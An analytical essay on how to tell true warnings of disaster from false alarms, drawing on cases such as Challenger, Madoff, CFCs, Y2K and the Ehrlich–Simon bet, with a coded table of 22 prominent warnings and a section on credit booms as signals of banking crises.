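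The features of the person giving the warning are more promising. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke told an MIT audience that a Cassandra must be a recognised expert who has studied the data. He also says that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before, which anyone can look up. These features resemble Mazur's hallmark of normal research at a recognised institution. But Mazur compared true warnings with false ones, while Clarke and Eddy derived their features from people who were right, so their cases give no likelihood ratio for any feature.

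Clarke's other test is whether the warner has shared the data and invited colleagues to find mistakes. He applies it to the climate scientist James Hansen, who expects the sea to rise much faster than the UN's climate panel does. Clarke says Hansen's critics accuse him of leaps of faith but never say that his data are wrong. However, a warning can draw the wrong conclusion from good data. The saccharin alarm, for example, rested on sound experiments with rats and would have passed the test.

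Bayesian Investor tried the checklist on Madoff, one of the book's own cases. He scored the person giving the warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and both the warning and the critics low, and concluded that the book's advice would have given the Madoff warnings somewhat low priority. He expects that Clarke and Eddy would disagree with some of his scores, which is a problem for a checklist. He kept getting "maybe" for other warnings, including those about Al Qaeda in the late 1990s.

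### The shuttle flights that came back

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to hold back the hot gas. NASA officials questioned their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

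The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), also examined the lead-up to earlier shuttle flights. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several of them. Each time, engineers at Thiokol and NASA studied the damage and decided that the risk was acceptable, and each safe return made them more confident. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his management that a failed seal could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. Five more shuttle flights returned safely before the *Challenger* disaster.

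Worries about O-rings preceded many safe flights, so a manager who remembered those flights had some reason to discount the next warning. The strength of that reason depends on what counts as a warning. By Vaughan's account, Thiokol had never recommended against a launch before Challenger, so if only such recommendations count, the one warning was followed by a disaster. If earlier worries count too, one loss in the six flights after Boisjoly's letter is still a terrible rate, and the five safe returns did not show that he was wrong.

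The participants that night also overlooked the evidence from flights with undamaged joints. The engineers said that the worst damage had followed the coldest launch, at 53°F (12°C). But gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so the link with temperature looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all the earlier flights, damaged and undamaged. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than half a percent. Looking only at flights with damage was the same mistake as studying only disasters, and in this case including the other flights would have strengthened the warning.

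Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, also objected to the launch. It told NASA that morning that it could not guarantee safety because of ice on the launch pad. Ice played no part in the accident, and popular retellings seldom mention this warning. But Rockwell feared for the tiles that protected the orbiter on its return, and the flight did not last long enough to test them, so the warning was not exactly a false alarm.

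### One letter among thousands

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, worked out around 2000 that Madoff's returns could not be real. Clarke says Markopolos went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, six times with formulas and charts. The SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, but those came from several people. Madoff's scheme collapsed in December 2008.

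Tips to regulators are one of the few kinds of alarm that anyone counts. They are private, so they are not warnings in the sense used here, and most frauds are not systemic. In 2010 Congress created a whistleblower programme under which the SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. About 27 percent of all tips concerned offering fraud, the category that would probably include a scheme like Madoff's.

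In the same year, the SEC granted awards to 48 people in 31 cases, roughly one person for every 560 tips, or one for every 310 excluding tips from the two prolific informants. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the SEC made 65 awards, worth more than $158 million, in the year to September 2026. That is about one for every 415 tips if the number of tips stayed the same.

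These figures are well below the share of tips that are accurate, because the SEC pays only if the information is original and leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. It denied awards to 275 people in 2025. Awards also often come years after the tip. Most importantly, an accurate tip that the SEC ignores earns nothing, so Markopolos's tips would count as failures by this measure.

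Enforcement figures allow another rough comparison. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, and closed 1,095 investigations without taking action. The following year, the SEC (2026) filed 235 new enforcement actions, not counting those that followed from earlier cases. That is about one for every 230 tips, though some actions rest on several tips and others on none. Even if the number of sound whistleblower tips were ten times the number that led to awards, only about 2 or 3 percent of whistleblower tips would be sound.

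An SEC lawyer who opened one of Markopolos's letters therefore had good reason to think it was probably a false alarm. That does not excuse the SEC, because the accusation was easy to check. A few inquiries to the firms on the other side of Madoff's supposed trades would have shown that he wasn't making them. When precision is low, the sensible response to an alarm is often a quick check, which wastes little effort if the alarm is false.

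### Whitney's second forecast

In their chapter on 2008, Clarke and Eddy present the bank analyst Meredith Whitney as the person who gave the warning. On 31 October 2007 she wrote that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend or sell assets to raise more than $30 billion. Citigroup's chief executive left within days, the bank cut its dividend in January 2008, and the government rescued it that November. Her forecast was specific and came true quickly. Bayesian Investor is still unimpressed, because thousands of similarly competent people say that something is wrong with a particular company, and he ignores most of them.

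In December 2010 Whitney told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* to expect 50 to 100 or more sizeable defaults by American cities, counties and states, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Asked when, she said it would be something to worry about within the next 12 months. Already nervous investors pulled billions out of municipal bond funds. The wave of defaults did not come in 2011, and investors who kept their municipal bonds typically earned more than 10 percent that year. Jefferson County in Alabama went bankrupt in November 2011 with about $4 billion of debt, and Detroit followed in 2013 with about $18 billion in debts and other obligations. Puerto Rico, which owed more than $70 billion, began to default in 2015. These three cases were spread over several years, and their combined debts were still less than the hundreds of billions she predicted.

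Whitney's forecast was a false alarm on any reasonable deadline, although her wording left it unclear whether she expected the defaults within 12 months or only worry about them. Two of Clarke's tests would have given an investor in 2010 reason to doubt her, because her expertise was in banks rather than public finance and she had already predicted one disaster. Other tests counted in her favor, because she had studied state budgets at length and felt strongly about her conclusion. Many of her loudest critics, who turned out to be right, managed municipal bonds for a living, and the checklist treats a professional stake like that as a reason to suspect the criticism.

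### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack of December 1941, Roberta Wohlstetter explains why old warnings look so clear. She distinguishes signals, information that points to the coming danger, from noise, the mass of information that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. American officials had plenty of signals. In January 1941 the ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. That September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour, and the Americans, who had broken the code, read the message.

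Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Tokyo was asking its people in other ports about ships, as well as those in Honolulu, and much of the other evidence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. The army in Hawaii had gone on alert against a possible raid in June 1940, and none came. Wohlstetter concludes that officials had the relevant material but also had too much irrelevant material. After the attack, the messages that mattered were easy to pick out, and the rest no longer seemed worth reading. Later experiments on hindsight bias support her.

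### How warnings get blocked

Tracing a disaster backwards is a good way to learn why a sound warning had no effect. This does not require a count of false alarms, but it does require more detail than a tally of 31 or 88 cases can include. Vaughan first suspected that NASA's managers had broken the rules to keep to their schedule. After reading the documents, she concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules, and that the rules themselves let a growing risk pass as normal. Punishing rule-breakers would therefore not have fixed the problem.

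In other cases, warnings went unheeded for different reasons. Clarke says the SEC failed to act on warnings about Madoff because its lawyers could not follow a mathematical argument. Bayesian Investor doubts this, since the lawyers could simply have noticed how many experts distrusted Madoff. At Equifax, the credit-reporting company hacked in 2017, Clarke says a data scientist had repeatedly warned of the weakness, but several people shared responsibility for acting and none did.

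The European Environment Agency points to a more general obstacle. The costs of prevention are usually short-term and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread more widely. One warning in the agency's volume did get a quick response. In September 1854 the physician John Snow asked the authorities in London to remove the handle of a water pump that he blamed for a cholera outbreak. They did so the next day, although the medical establishment rejected his theory and the outbreak was already declining. Removing the handle risked little more than annoying some residents. Ending the use of asbestos would have put an industry out of business, and even what the agency calls "loud and late" warnings about it went unheeded for decades.

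The most informative cases are those in which one person listened to a warning and another did not. Before the 2011 tsunami, several people had warned that Japan's coastal defences were inadequate, citing evidence of a huge wave in the year 869. At least one was believed, and the nuclear plant concerned was high enough to survive. Bayesian Investor complains that Clarke and Eddy's book offers little to explain the difference, except that the successful warner was perhaps more confident or louder. He also notes that the wave killed people at official evacuation sites, whose planners had less excuse than the nuclear engineers, and that the book spends two sentences on this. Systematically comparing warnings that were heeded with similar ones that were ignored would reveal more about what gets a warning heard than studying another seven disasters.

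Removing the obstacles would let through false warnings as well as true ones. A regulator that made it easy for every analyst to reach its director would hear from the next Markopolos, but also from the two people who send 12,000 tips a year. Clarke and Eddy want the American government to set up a small office to examine unusual warnings. Bayesian Investor expects little from it but thinks it cheap enough to try. If the office's staff recorded every warning, including the ones they dismissed, they would also collect the false alarms that are missed when researchers start from disasters and trace back to the warnings.

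## A list of prominent warnings, coded by one set of rules

Mazur and Hansen drew their cases from books that other people had compiled, and neither looked at finance. Another approach is to write the rules first, then apply them to the technological and financial warnings that people cite most often when they argue about doomsayers. Its weakness is that anyone who draws up such a list today already knows how the warnings turned out. But it shows which cases are hard to classify and how much they change the total.

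### The rules

The list includes a warning if a named person or body gave it on a known date and it had wide coverage or official standing. The predicted harm must be on the scale of a country or larger. At least ten years must have passed since the warning, unless the warner set a shorter deadline. One example is the 1998 statement by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that the year 2000 computer bug was likely to cause significant short-term economic damage.

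These rules exclude one well-known success. In October 2021 the law professor Ryan Clements argued that algorithmic stablecoins were built to fail. These are cryptocurrencies that hold their price at a dollar through trading incentives instead of reserves. The largest, TerraUSD, collapsed in May 2022, and investors lost about $40 billion. But Clements gave no deadline, and ten years have not passed since his warning. Including it because it has already come true would bias the count toward successes, since a warning without a deadline can't be counted as a failure until the ten years are up.

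Each warning has until its own deadline to come true, or fifteen years if it gave none. The fifteen-year limit is arbitrary, and a ten-year limit would change the code for one warning. A warning counts as a hit only if the harm came in time and roughly by the route the warner described. If the harm came by another route, the warning counts as right for the wrong reason.

If the harm did not occur, it counts as averted when there is evidence of both a real danger and a sufficient response. Otherwise, the warning counts as a false alarm. A warning about what would follow from a particular event, such as a nuclear war, stays undecided if the event never happened.

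| Warning and year | What the warner predicted | By when | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Ehrlich, biologist (1968) | Hundreds of millions of people starve | 1970s | Famines killed far fewer, and food per person rose | False alarm |
| Harold Johnston, chemist (1971) | 500 supersonic airliners destroy up to half the ozone layer | Once the fleet flies | Nobody built the fleet | Undecided |
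| Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists (1974) | CFC gases thin the ozone layer | Over decades | An ozone hole opened, and a treaty ended most CFC production | Averted |
| Paul Berg and ten other biologists (1974) | Bacteria with spliced genes might escape and spread disease | No date | Gene splicing became routine, with no such outbreak | False alarm |
| Wallace Broecker, geochemist (1975) | Warming beyond the range of the past 1,000 years | 2000 | Temperatures probably passed that range in the 1990s | Hit |
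| *Newsweek* (1975) | A cooling climate cuts farm productivity | 2000 | Temperatures and crop yields rose | False alarm |
| Union of Concerned Scientists (1977) | Severe reactor accidents are much likelier than officials think | No date | A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979 | Hit |
| Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and colleagues (1983) | Smoke from a nuclear war freezes whole continents | After such a war | No nuclear war | Undecided |
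| Winn Schwartau, security consultant (1991) | An "electronic Pearl Harbor" in the United States | No date | No computer attack on that scale | False alarm |
| Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, oil experts (1998) | World output of conventional oil starts to fall | About 2008 | Conventional output levelled off, but total output kept rising | False alarm |
| Brooksley Born, US regulator (1998) | Hidden positions in derivatives threaten the economy | No date | Derivatives nearly sank the insurer AIG in 2008 | Hit |
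| OECD (1998) | The year 2000 bug causes significant economic damage | 2000 | Minor failures | False alarm |
| Bill Joy, computer scientist (2000) | Self-replicating nanomachines could destroy life on Earth | Machines likely by about 2020 | Nobody has built such machines | False alarm |
| Robert Shiller, economist (2000) | Overpriced American shares do badly | Next decade or so | The S&P 500 index fell by almost half by October 2002 | Hit |
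| Gordon Chang, lawyer (2001) | Insolvent state banks help to bring down China's government | 2011 | The government refinanced the banks and survived | False alarm |
| Raghuram Rajan, IMF economist (2005) | Hidden risks could freeze lending between banks | No date | Lending between banks froze in August 2007 | Hit |
| Brad Setser and Nouriel Roubini, economists (2005) | A flight from the dollar sets off an American crisis | Within a few years | The crisis started in mortgages, and the dollar rose | Right for the wrong reason |
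| Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, plaintiffs in a lawsuit (2008) | The Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth | Once it runs | It has run without harm | False alarm |
| 23 academics, economists and money managers (2010) | Federal Reserve bond purchases risk inflation | No date | Inflation surged in 2021, after a pandemic | Right for the wrong reason |
| Meredith Whitney, bank analyst (2010) | 50 to 100 or more sizeable municipal defaults | About 2011 | A few large ones over several years | False alarm |
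| Citigroup economists (2012) | Greece leaves the euro, with a chance of about 90 percent | 12 to 18 months | Greece stayed | Averted |
| US Centers for Disease Control (2014) | Up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in two countries without further action | January 2015 | About 29,000 cases in West Africa | Averted |

### Codes that could go the other way

Berg and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence built up that the weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to spread. Researchers have since done the postponed kinds of experiment many times without causing an epidemic, so caution doesn't explain why none occurred. But the pause did little harm, and Berg's group had said only that the risk was unknown and worth checking.

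Congress cancelled the American supersonic aircraft in March 1971, mainly over cost and noise, months before Johnston published his estimate, so he can't claim to have stopped the fleet. Later calculations of the effect on ozone rose and fell for years. The question is still open. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), written by international experts and hosted by NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency, lists a proposed new supersonic fleet among its heightened concerns.

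The reactor case is the weakest of the five hits. An official study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had together run for perhaps 450 years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so that estimate implied about a 2 percent chance of a meltdown by then. The critics were evidently right that the official figure was too low. But very little radiation escaped, and a strict coder could say that the national disaster they feared never happened in the United States.

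The Citigroup forecast appeared in the same week of July 2012 that Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. Investors had been charging Spain more than 7 percent interest on ten-year loans, and those rates fell sharply after the European Central Bank set out a plan to buy troubled countries' bonds. The danger therefore seems to have been real and the response sufficient, though nobody can say whether 90 percent was the right figure. The Ebola forecast assumed that people would not change their behaviour, but they did. Liberia's cases began to fall while foreign governments were still building many of the new treatment centres, so the model may also have overestimated how fast the disease would spread.

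Whether Shiller counts as a hit depends on which of his warnings is coded. He told the Federal Reserve in December 1996 that shares were overpriced, and the S&P 500 then more than doubled before it fell. At its 2002 low it was still slightly above its level on the day of that first warning. An investor who sold in 1996 would have missed several years of dividends and avoided a fall that only returned prices to about their 1996 level.

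### Born, Rajan and the 2010 letter

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, asked the public whether privately traded derivatives needed more rules. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond. Born, who chaired the commission, told Congress that summer that no federal regulator knew what positions traders held, and that those positions could threaten the economy.

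The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission had already objected jointly on the day the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published its questions. They feared that merely raising the matter would make traders doubt whether existing contracts were legally valid, which could disturb the market. In September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with derivatives of more than $1 trillion in face value, nearly collapsed, and 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to save it. Congress nevertheless stopped the commission from acting that October, and in 2000 it exempted most such contracts from regulation.

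Ten years after Born's warning, AIG could not pay what it owed on derivatives that insured other firms against losses on mortgage bonds. The government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. Born had not mentioned mortgages, and the kind of contract that ruined AIG barely existed in 1998. The case still counts as a hit because events followed the route she had warned about. A large firm built up positions that no regulator could see, and its failure threatened the firms it traded with.

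Rajan's warning is the clearer case. At a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005, he argued that fund managers' pay rewarded them for taking risks that rarely go wrong but do great damage when they do. He also thought banks had kept some of the worst risks on their own books, so in a crisis they might doubt one another's solvency and stop lending to one another. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the audience that the premise was misguided. Two years later, banks did begin to doubt one another's solvency and cut back their lending to one another.

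But Rajan had called the chance of a meltdown small, though greater than before. If no crisis had occurred by 2020, the table would list his warning as a false alarm, even though his argument would have been just as reasonable.

The 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke is the warning whose code depends on the fifteen-year limit. The Federal Reserve completed the $600 billion of purchases in June 2011. Annual inflation peaked at 3.9 percent that September and then stayed below 3 percent for most of the decade. It reached 5 percent in May 2021, ten and a half years after the letter. The letter is therefore coded as right for the wrong reason, but it would be a false alarm under a ten-year limit.

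The Federal Reserve's much larger purchases from 2020 to 2022, about $4.6 trillion, probably contributed to that inflation, but they coincided with trillions of dollars in government payments to households and with disrupted supply chains.

### CFCs

Molina and Rowland argued in *Nature* in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would make them release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The US National Academy of Sciences' forecast of the eventual ozone loss then fell from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. A sceptic in 1984 could reasonably have said that the threat was shrinking.

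In 1985 Joe Farman's team reported that springtime ozone over its Antarctic stations had fallen by about 40 percent. No forecast had included this ozone hole, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles. The original warning was wrong about where and how fast ozone would be lost but right about the cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it into a near-total ban.

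Counting the rest of the harm as averted requires an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which nobody regulated the gases and production grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Ozone over the tropics collapsed in the 2050s, and by 2060 the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers. In the real world, the loss outside the polar regions has been a few percent.

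The assumption of 3 percent growth for 85 years favors the treaty, since companies might have found substitutes anyway, or governments might have acted once skin cancers rose. But the case does not depend on the model's projections for later decades, because the Antarctic hole had already shown that the gases destroy ozone on a large scale.

Measurements also show that the response worked. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, an article from WMO, the UN's weather agency. The size of the hole is a noisier measure because it varies with the weather. In 2025 the ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average (WMO 2026). But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an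 unusually strong ring of winds kept the polar air cold.

A reader who looked only at 2025 would overrate the treaty, and would think it had failed after looking only at 2026. Paul Newman, who led the simulation, told NOAA (2026) that the latest hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or 10 to 20 percent of its average size, if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

The recovery is slow and incomplete. NOAA's 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 in most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. It assigns low confidence to the evidence so far that total ozone outside Antarctica is recovering. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that chemical plants are slowing the recovery by emitting the same gases, which the treaty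 allows them to use as raw materials. The case still counts as an averted harm, and few other warnings have left such a full record of both the danger and the response.

### The year 2000 bug

Many old programs stored years as two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. People first worried about this in banks' and governments' mainframes, then in personal computers, and finally in lifts, vehicles and vending machines. *Slate*'s *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* estimates that governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The failures included an outage of several hours in some satellites, which would have been big news in any other week, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*

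People disagree about whether Y2K spending prevented a disaster or there was nothing to prevent. Countries that spent little offer a test. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005), by an economist who had doubted the alarm beforehand, relies mainly on Italy. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and its head thought that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Repairs were limited to critical systems. Russia's defence ministry skipped line-by-line checks of programs for lack of time, according to a Pentagon message described by Nextgov (1999).

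Forecasters had expected such countries to suffer. In early 1999 they thought half of Japan's companies would have a critical failure, compared with 15 percent in the United States, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and an official in Paraguay thought his government would have to declare martial law. Japan, Italy, Germany and Paraguay all came through about as well as the countries that had spent heavily.

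There are two serious objections to reading this as proof of waste. Poorer countries had fewer computers, which The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gives as part of the explanation. According to USINFO (2000), a spending index from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, an intergovernmental clearing house, showed that countries spent roughly in proportion to their dependence on computers. If so, Italy spent less mainly because it had less to fix.

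The low spenders also got help. Motorola, for example, paid for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over the new year, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a press report reposted by the Cult Education Institute. But the report also gives a simpler explanation, that analysts had badly overestimated how much the world depended on computers.

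Quiggin answers that Italy is a rich country full of computers, and that countries with older machines ought to have had more trouble, not less. His better evidence comes from within the high-spending countries, where technology and culture were the same for everyone. Many small firms and schools there had done little, and they reopened in January with few problems. A White House council on the bug had worried about America's 23 million small businesses but afterwards received few reports of failures among them.

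It also noted that more than 70 percent of companies had encountered the Y2K bug before the new year and fixed it without the public noticing. Gartner, a consulting firm, had expected 35 percent of the failures to come in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin argues that since no critical system failed in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was zero such failures.

Neither comparison shows what would have happened if banks and tax offices had left their mainframes alone, because almost none did. Small firms mostly ran personal computers, which are much easier to repair after a failure. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* mentions an American state that left three computers unfixed, and all three shut down. Comparing large and small spenders can show that much of the extra spending was unnecessary, but not that the first repairs were unnecessary. Nobody seems to have measured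 how much of the money was wasted. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems, guesses in Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* that 80 to 90 percent was well targeted, while Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted.

The table lists the Y2K bug as a false alarm because the predicted harm was national economic damage, and there is no good evidence that economies that prepared little came close to it. A coder who thinks the mainframe repairs prevented a breakdown in payments would choose "averted" instead.

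Quiggin also explains why so few officials argued for spending less. Someone who proposed fixing systems only when they failed would gain little if that went well and would be blamed for any breakdown, while someone who demanded complete repairs could claim that the repairs had prevented any failures that did not occur.

### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

Ehrlich's forecast in *The Population Bomb* was wrong. He had written that hundreds of millions of people would starve in spite of any emergency programme, so he couldn't claim afterwards that better harvests had averted the harm. Most people who call him a failed prophet cite his bet about metal prices instead.

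In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals they chose (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) would rise by 1990, after inflation. They notionally bought $200 worth of each, and the loser would pay the difference. All five became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. Most environmental economics textbooks now include the bet, often as proof that human ingenuity beats scarcity.

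Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran Ehrlich's bet with Simon for every possible starting year from 1900, using the same five metals and American prices up to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 ten-year bets, or 61 percent, and 59 percent of the 83 bets over 25 years. The actual bet began in 1980, and that decade was one of the 15 worst for his side.

This doesn't show that metals are running out. A ten-year bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its years with one that starts in 1951, so 108 years contain only about ten independent decades. If each decade were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win six or more of the ten about 38 percent of the time. The data also end in 2007, near the top of a boom in metal prices. Ehrlich's average gain was 10.5 percent over ten years, or about 1 percent a year, and 13.8 percent over 25 years, or about half a percent a year.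 An earlier study that used separate decades found that Simon would have won five of ten, as well as a bet over the whole century. Hannah Ritchie's 2024 rerun, which Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* summarises, also finds that the winner changes from decade to decade.

The reruns show how little we can learn about a forecaster from one outcome. Someone who knew nothing about mining but warned every year from 1900 to 1997 that these metals would cost more ten years later would have been right 61 percent of the time, a better record than most of the warners in the table. That high precision reflects only how often prices rose. Because this person warns in the harmless years too, the likelihood ratio is exactly one and the warnings carry no information.

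The two men never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a set of mainly environmental measures, while Simon wanted measures of human welfare. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* checks Simon's measures and finds that he would have lost on only one, skin cancer rates. Food supply per person rose, and life expectancy went from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. Over the same ten years, one side could have claimed victory on people's lives and the other on the state of the atmosphere. The famine warning is easier to judge than the bet because Ehrlich had said what would happen to people.

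### The ice age that scientists did not predict

People sometimes blame a group for an alarm it never raised. Climate scientists as a group did not predict an ice age in the 1970s, though people often cite this supposed prediction as a reason not to take them seriously. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979 on how the climate would change over the coming decades or century. They found seven papers that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that were neutral. By 1983, the warming papers had received 2,043 citations and the cooling papers 325.

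Peterson and his colleagues set out to refute a myth and knew which side had been right, which could have biased their coding. They also counted some papers as warming that only estimated the effect of more carbon dioxide and made no forecast. But bias could hardly explain a gap this large. Even if all 20 neutral papers were counted as cooling, warming papers would still outnumber cooling papers 44 to 27. A separate survey of 24 leading climatologists in 1977 found that they tended to expect slight warming.

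The memory does have a basis. Average temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, mostly in the northern hemisphere, and in 1971 two scientists calculated that a fourfold increase in dust and smoke particles could bring on an ice age. Critics soon found that the calculation overestimated the cooling. After some harsh winters, *Newsweek* reported in 1975 that meteorologists were almost unanimous that the cooling trend would reduce farm productivity for the rest of the century. Journalists were divided too, and that year the *New York Times* ran one article on a possible major cooling and another on a warming trend.

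The table therefore lists *Newsweek* as a false alarm and Broecker, whose paper on global warming appeared in *Science* a few months later, as a hit. Someone who remembers the decade by its magazines will conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. By 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council was warning of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled, and its report did not mention cooling.

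### The total under three rules

The table contains five hits, ten false alarms, three averted harms, two undecided warnings and two warnings that were right for the wrong reason. Without the last two groups, the share of warnings that proved right depends on how the averted harms are counted.

| Averted harms count as | Right | Warnings counted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 | 18 | 44% |
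| Nothing (left out) | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| False alarms | 5 | 18 | 28% |

How three of the 22 cases are counted thus changes the share by 17 percentage points. Counting them as false alarms is hard to defend for CFCs, but a newspaper reader who remembers only that the disaster never came counts them that way. Including the two warnings that were right for the wrong reason widens the range, which then runs from 25 percent if they count as false to 50 percent if they count as hits. Recoding the year 2000 bug as averted raises the first row to 50 percent and the second to 36 percent. Recoding the reactor critics as false alarms lowers the second row to 27 percent.

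The financial warnings did better than the others, with three hits and two false alarms, while the others had two hits and eight false alarms. This is weak evidence that economists forecast better than chemists, because the financial hits all concern the same crisis. Born and Rajan warned of different parts of it, and Setser and Roubini warned of it but were wrong about how it would start. In *The (almost) dollar crisis of 2007*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Setser concedes that the chain broke in New York and London first. Without that crisis, the financial warnings would have a much worse record.

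None of these percentages estimates how often prominent warnings come true, because the list is not a representative sample of them. Few people outside Washington would remember Born's questions about derivatives if AIG had survived, and few would remember Whitney's forecast if it had been roughly right. The choice of cases affects the percentages more than the rule for averted harms does. If the seven accurate warnings in Clarke and Eddy's book all met the entry rules, adding them would raise the middle figure from 33 to 55 percent. Adding seven more failed doomsday predictions, which are easy to find, would lower it to 23 percent.

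## Credit booms as crisis signals: hits and false alarms in 42 countries

Economists who study banking crises take every country and year with usable statistics, apply a formula that turns a danger signal on or off, and check whether a crisis followed. They therefore don't have to decide which warnings are prominent enough to count. They can also count the years when the signal was off and no crisis followed, a count that is missing for warnings about technology. With it, they can calculate the signal's false-alarm rate and likelihood ratio.

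Nobody announced most of these signals at the time. Economists worked them out years later from official statistics, so the count of hits and false alarms shows how well a rule would have predicted crises but is weak evidence of how well people warn.

### From weak predictors to credit booms

Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart reported in *The Twin Crises* (1999) that a weak economy often came before a crisis, but not reliably enough to be of much use for prediction. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe (2002) had more success with a narrower idea, finding that banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999 tended to follow rapid growth in lending and in the prices of assets such as shares and houses. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor then showed in *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012) that lending growth predicts crises, though only modestly. When lending grew one standard deviation (a typical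 amount of variation) faster than usual, the probability of a crisis over the next five years rose by 2.8 percentage points.

Effects this small did not rule out the view that crises come without warning. Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary in 2008, and Tim Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, have both since said that nobody can reliably predict them.

### The red zone

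Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Predictable Financial Crises* that averaging over all lending growth hid a stronger pattern. Their data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, a total of 1,281 country-years (one country in one year). A crisis began in 50 of these, or about 4 percent. They took the crisis dates from a list by Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong. On that list a crisis begins when bank shares fall more than 30 percent from their peak and historical accounts describe widespread bank failures, or when the accounts describe a severe withdrawal of short-term funding from banks.

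A country is in what they call the red zone when debt and prices have both grown fast over the previous three years.

| Red zone | Growth in debt over three years | Growth in prices over three years, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Debt of non-financial companies up by more than 9 percentage points of GDP | Share prices up by more than about 30% |
| Household | Household debt up by more than 7.6 percentage points of GDP | House prices up by more than about 13.5% |

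The thresholds come from the data. Only a fifth of country-years exceeded the debt threshold, and a third exceeded the price threshold.

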